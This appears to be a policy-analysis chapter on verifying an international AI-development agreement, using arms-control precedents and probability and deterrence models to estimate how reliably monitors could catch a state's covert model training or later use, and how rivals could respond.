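No arms-control treaty lets its parties catch every violation. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this too lenient, because the United States would suffer politically if the Soviet Union broke even minor rules at will. Its standard of "effective verification" also covered violations that posed no military threat but might need a political response.

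In practice the two standards were much alike. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister 2005) quotes the definition that Paul Nitze, a negotiator under Reagan, gave the Senate: monitors had to detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side its benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that monitors should be able to detect patterns of small violations that posed no immediate risk. *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* (Ford 2011) calls this the Baker-Nitze test and says it covers violations that matter individually or cumulatively.

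Officials never agreed on what counted as a significant violation. The START II treaty would have limited the United States and Russia to 3,500 deployed warheads each, and Defense Secretary William Perry told senators that a significant violation would have to add many hundreds. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995) sets a lower threshold but still accepts some uncertainty, because the United States could put more warheads on its submarines' missiles and return B-1B bombers to nuclear duty. The committee thought these steps would offset even 2,500 extra Russian warheads in the near term.

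The State Department used the same reasoning in 2010 to defend a later treaty, New START. The department wrote in a report obtained by The Washington Times (2010) that Russian cheating would have "little effect if any" on America's ability to retaliate. Senator John McCain asked what the point of a treaty was if cheating had no consequences.

A state whose rival has a covert model may not have a comparable reserve. Ford points out that when each side had 30,000 warheads, monitors could miss many without upsetting the balance, but the margin for error shrinks as the permitted number approaches zero. The margin would also vary between AI treaties, since a hidden cluster matters far more after a shutdown than when excellent models are permitted.

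Monitors can miss a model's secret training and still meet the Baker-Nitze test if they detect the model's use in time for other states to deny the cheater the benefit.

### Combining the two chances

Let t be the probability that monitors catch the training, and d the probability that they catch the use in time, given that they missed the training. The cheater escapes only if both searches fail, so:

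Chance of catching the cheater = 1 − (1 − t)(1 − d)

If t is 80 per cent, one cheater in five gets through training. If d is 50 per cent, monitors catch half of those later, which brings the total to 90 per cent. Rearranging the formula gives the t that monitors need to reach a particular total:

t = 1 − (1 − total) ÷ (1 − d)

| Chance of catching use in time (d) | t needed for a 90 per cent total | For 95 per cent | For 99 per cent |
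|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 per cent | 95 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 87 per cent | 93 per cent | 98.7 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 90 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 60 per cent | 80 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 0 | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |

A low chance of detecting use after training has gone unseen does little to relax the demands on detecting training. Raising d from zero to 25 per cent lowers the t needed for a 90 per cent total chance of detection by about three percentage points, while raising d from 50 to 75 per cent lowers it by 20.

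Lowering the required chance of detecting training by even a few percentage points could save inspectors a lot of work. Take the earlier example of a training run split among 13 hidden groups of chips, each behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Inspectors who visited possible hosts at random would need about 38,000 visits over two years for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one group. They would need about 34,000 for an 87 per cent chance and about 27,000 for an 80 per cent chance.

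### Cheaters who hide well

The formula works only if d describes cheaters who escaped detection during training, and those are not typical cheaters. Suppose there are 100 careless attempts to cheat and 100 careful ones. During training, monitors catch 95 of the careless attempts but only 50 of the careful ones. Once a model is in use, they have an 80 per cent chance of catching a careless cheater and a 10 per cent chance of catching a careful one.

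The average of those two figures is 45 per cent, but by then only five careless cheaters are left, along with 50 careful ones. Monitors catch four of the careless and five of the careful, or nine out of 55, so d is only 16 per cent. An official who used the average would expect to catch 85 per cent of all cheaters, but the true figure is 77 per cent.

A government testing its own monitors could easily overestimate how well they would detect the use of a model whose training they had missed. If it asked them to find models in use at a random selection of secret sites, they would probably do well, partly because many of those sites would be badly hidden. A fair test would include only sites where the same monitors had already failed to notice the training.

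The cheater also chooses how to use the model, so Baker and colleagues' point about hiding places applies to uses too. Monitors might have a 90 per cent chance of noticing an automated industry and a 5 per cent chance of noticing codebreaking. If codebreaking would give the cheater most of what it wants, d is much closer to 5 per cent than to the average of the two.

The gap between the average and the true d is smaller when the two searches rely on different evidence. Unlike satellite searches, searches that follow people and money depend little on finding the building that hid the training. Scher suggests checking financial records for chip rentals and hiring, and interviewing researchers and people close to them. A government that uses its model may also have to tell analysts, hackers or officers about it who had no part in training it, and any of them could talk. Scher proposes that world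 leaders publicly declare that taking part in covert AI development is a serious offence, even under orders, which might make some of these people less willing to help.

### Detections that come too late

A discovery counts towards d only if monitors find the model before the cheater's lead becomes decisive, so a method that nearly always finds the model eventually can still add very little to d.

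Parshall designed the search for hidden groups of chips to succeed within about two years, because a training run that lasted much longer would fall behind one that started later with better chips and methods. A rival that has to respond may have far less time. If inspectors search fast enough to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of 13 groups within two years, they have a 76 per cent chance within one year and only a 20 per cent chance within two months.

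Governments also take time to decide what the evidence means. Krass, writing on arms-control verification, considers the boundary between detection and the politics of response the most critical point in the process. If monitors find the model in time in half of cases, and their government acts soon enough in 60 per cent of those, d is 30 per cent.

Governments have often preferred not to act on evidence of violations. Ford recalls that in 1998 President Bill Clinton said a law imposing automatic sanctions put enormous pressure on officials to "fudge" the facts. For years, Clinton was able to put off a decision about Chinese missile transfers to Pakistan because of arguments about how certain the evidence had to be. In 1994 the United States set aside its assessment that North Korea probably had one or two nuclear weapons, because it wanted an agreement that would stop North Korea from making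 many more. Ifft concludes from the cases of North Korea, Iraq and Iran that responding effectively to violations has probably been the weakest part of verification.

The same arguments would arise over a covert model, since the evidence from its use would usually be ambiguous. Negotiators could try to prevent delay by agreeing on automatic penalties, but Clinton's remark suggests that officials might then be slower to confirm a violation.

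### What would deter a cheater?

Monitors may not need to catch 90 per cent of cheaters if a lower chance is enough to discourage governments from trying. Suppose a state that cheats successfully gains something compared with keeping the agreement, and a state that gets caught loses the gain and pays a penalty. If p is the chance of getting caught, the expected result of cheating is:

(1 − p) × gain − p × penalty

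Cheating is worthwhile when this is above zero, which happens when:

p < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from cheating is tiny, hardly any monitoring is needed. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, for example, limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed warheads each and had no verification provisions. According to Woolf, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that neither side had an interest in evading it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, however, monitors need to catch 90 per cent of cheaters.

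*Agreements Have a Clock* works through a case between these extremes. On Gan's illustrative scale, a pause in AI development is worth 2.5 to each of two countries, a secret advance that the other country fails to answer is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats undetected therefore gains 0.7. One that is caught loses 1.5, because the other country resumes development and both end up in the race. With these values, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

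That is much less than 90 per cent, and it makes a modest second chance of detection far more useful. If d is 25 per cent, monitors would need to catch only 9 per cent of training runs to reach a total of 32 per cent.

But Gan points out that a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut this to 10 per cent, monitoring would have to be about six times as intensive, which neither country in the example would accept. The most intensive monitoring that both would accept, at the start of the pause, gives about a 49 per cent chance of detection. Relying on deterrence therefore means trusting the other government to make roughly the calculation its rivals expect.

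The calculation also assumes that the other side can still impose the penalty. A state that has used its model to read its rival's communications or locate its submarines may have little to fear from sanctions or even an attack. If the penalty in Gan's example fell from 1.5 to 0.1, monitors would need to catch 88 per cent of cheaters. If it fell to zero, they would need to catch all of them. If a cheater would still be better off after being caught than if it had complied, no amount of monitoring would deter it.

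Monitors who catch the cheater during training avoid this problem, because the cheater has not yet used the model. The value of the second chance to catch the cheater depends on how much the cheater still loses if discovered later. Suppose d is 50 per cent and the cheater loses 1.5 if caught in training.

| What happens to a cheater caught in use | t needed to deter |
|---|---|
| It loses its gain and pays the full penalty of 1.5 | 0 |
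| It loses its gain but pays no penalty | 19 per cent |
| It keeps its whole gain | 32 per cent, as if nobody monitored use |

Monitoring use can also help without catching anyone. Woolf notes that hiding a violation adds to its cost and can make a cheater less confident that the weapon will be worth having. A government that uses its model on only a few targets for fear of detection also gets less from it, as the Allies did when they left some of their decrypted intelligence unused. If such caution halved the gain in Gan's example, the chance of detection needed to deter a violation would fall from 32 to 19 per cent.

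### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan's model has a leader and a follower. When they agree to pause, the follower is six months behind. It can catch up through its own research and by picking up what the leader already knows. The leader's knowledge provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but contributes less as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. If the follower breaks the agreement on the first day, it therefore needs 12 months to reach the leader's level instead of six.

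As the earlier example showed, this time shrinks while both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. Under these assumptions, the follower needs 8.6 months to catch up after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two years, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

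A treaty that set a fixed deadline for detection would gradually stop working. Suppose monitors had a year to find a violation. If one began a year into the pause and they found it ten months later, they would have met the deadline, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

The second chance shrinks faster than the whole period, because the cheater has to train the model first. Suppose training takes 145 days, as in the opening example, and monitors who have missed it take ten months on average to detect the model's use. If they are equally likely to find it at any moment, then:

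d = 1 − e^(−months left ÷ 10)

| Time since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Time left after training | d | t needed for a 90 per cent total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 7.2 months | 51 per cent | 79 per cent |
| 1 year | 8.6 months | 3.8 months | 32 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 2 years | 5.7 months | 1 month | 9 per cent | 89 per cent |

Training would also get faster as the cheater added chips, so monitors would probably have somewhat more time than the last two rows suggest. But a treaty that began with a useful second chance to catch the cheater could still lose most of it in two years, even if its rules stayed the same.

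More evenly matched countries start with less time to detect a secretly trained model in use. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. The training run in the example takes longer than that, leaving no time to detect the model in use. If the two countries had equally capable models, a secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once, and the time to respond would depend on how long a lead the cheater needed.

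Any delay in responding uses up the same time. In Gan's main example, the agreement remains worth its monitoring costs until month 18.9 if a country can restart development immediately, but only until month 10.9 if restarting takes two months. Verified safety research can make the agreement last longer. If the follower matched the leader's safety work, a pause would be safer and both countries would have more reason to keep it, so the agreement would remain worth its monitoring costs until month 25.5.

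These dates depend on strong assumptions. Gan assumes that once the follower overtakes the paused leader, the result is decisive and irreversible. But in the underlying simulation the leader recovers. Even if it stays paused for the full 36 months, it reaches AI that outperforms top human experts before the follower does. If a temporary lead does not decide the contest, the paused country has much longer to respond. Gan also leaves out false alarms, which would make governments slower to act.

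Another assumption is that the other country would restart. Gan tests this with the risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where an open race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Early in the pause, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join such a race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from cheating. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous.

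### "Information, not a warning"

Daley's complaint that late detection provides "information, not a warning" concerns an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, so that neither could surprise the other. Both would continue developing AI, without a cap. Late detection defeats the purpose of such an agreement because the surprise has already happened.

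Daley therefore wants monitors to check chips continuously during training, with a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity. The parties would also agree in advance on penalties that increase with the severity of the violation, such as extra inspections or loss of access to each other's markets.

But catching more training runs usually means seeing more of a rival's computing. Daley warns that this can set off a cycle in which a state that fears spying gives monitors less data, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the first state grows more afraid. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, which is partly why the Partial Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground tests.

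Even a modest second chance at detection therefore has some political value. If it lowered the required t from 90 to 80 per cent, the parties might agree to a level of access they would otherwise have refused. It could also tempt negotiators to assume an optimistic d to get an agreement. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, stresses that technical evidence can narrow the range of reasonable standards, but that political leaders decide how much risk to accept.

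### What could a rival still do?

A government that learns of a covert model late still has options. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American research organisation, argues more broadly that states would still have to deter and defeat violators even if verification were perfect. How well each option works depends on what the violator still needs.

Catching up is probably the most dependable response for a rival that has kept enough chips. With a million H100e, it could repeat the cheater's training run in about nine days, if it already knew how to train such a model. The chips would serve the same purpose as the spare warheads that reassured American senators. But catching up would end the restraint the agreement was meant to secure.

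Sanctions work slowly and are most useful against a cheater that still needs imports. They could delay a plan to automate an economy or build thousands of missiles, because both require chips, machines and materials, but they would do little to stop a codebreaking project that already had the 200 chips it needed.

Sabotage or an air strike could destroy the cheater's main cluster if the rival knew where it was. But an attack on a nuclear power could start a war, and a copy of the weights might survive elsewhere. The large covert model described earlier would need only 32 H100s to run again.

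Defensive measures carry less risk. A government that suspected codebreaking could change its encryption, and one that feared for its submarines could alter their patrols. Neither would need to prove who had cheated or find the facility involved. These steps would reduce the cheater's gain, and so the incentive to cheat, but they would not punish the cheater.

Daley is therefore right about a cheater that already has what it wanted. If the cheater still has to build weapons, buy chips or train a better model, late information can also serve as a warning of what comes next.

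### What can be undone?

A cheater that is discovered may agree to a settlement in which it gives up what it gained, but some gains are much easier to reverse than others.

| What the cheater has | Could a settlement reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Trained weights | No, because inspectors cannot rule out a hidden copy |
| A large stock of chips | Mostly, although a few hundred would be easy to keep back |
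| Weapons built with the model's help | Mostly, if inspectors can recognise and count them |
| Messages it has already read | No, although new encryption can protect later ones |
| Weapon designs and research methods | No, because people remember them and can copy the files |
| A lead in AI | Partly, as other states train comparable models |

A settlement that stopped the cheater from training a successor could still work even if the cheater kept the original weights, because permitted models would catch up with the secret one. In the earlier example, this would take about three years.

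Inspectors would do best to focus on chips, which they can count and take away. If a state had 100,000 hidden chips and gave up all but 200, it could run 1,000 agents instead of 500,000. That would be too few to automate an industry but enough to continue breaking codes.
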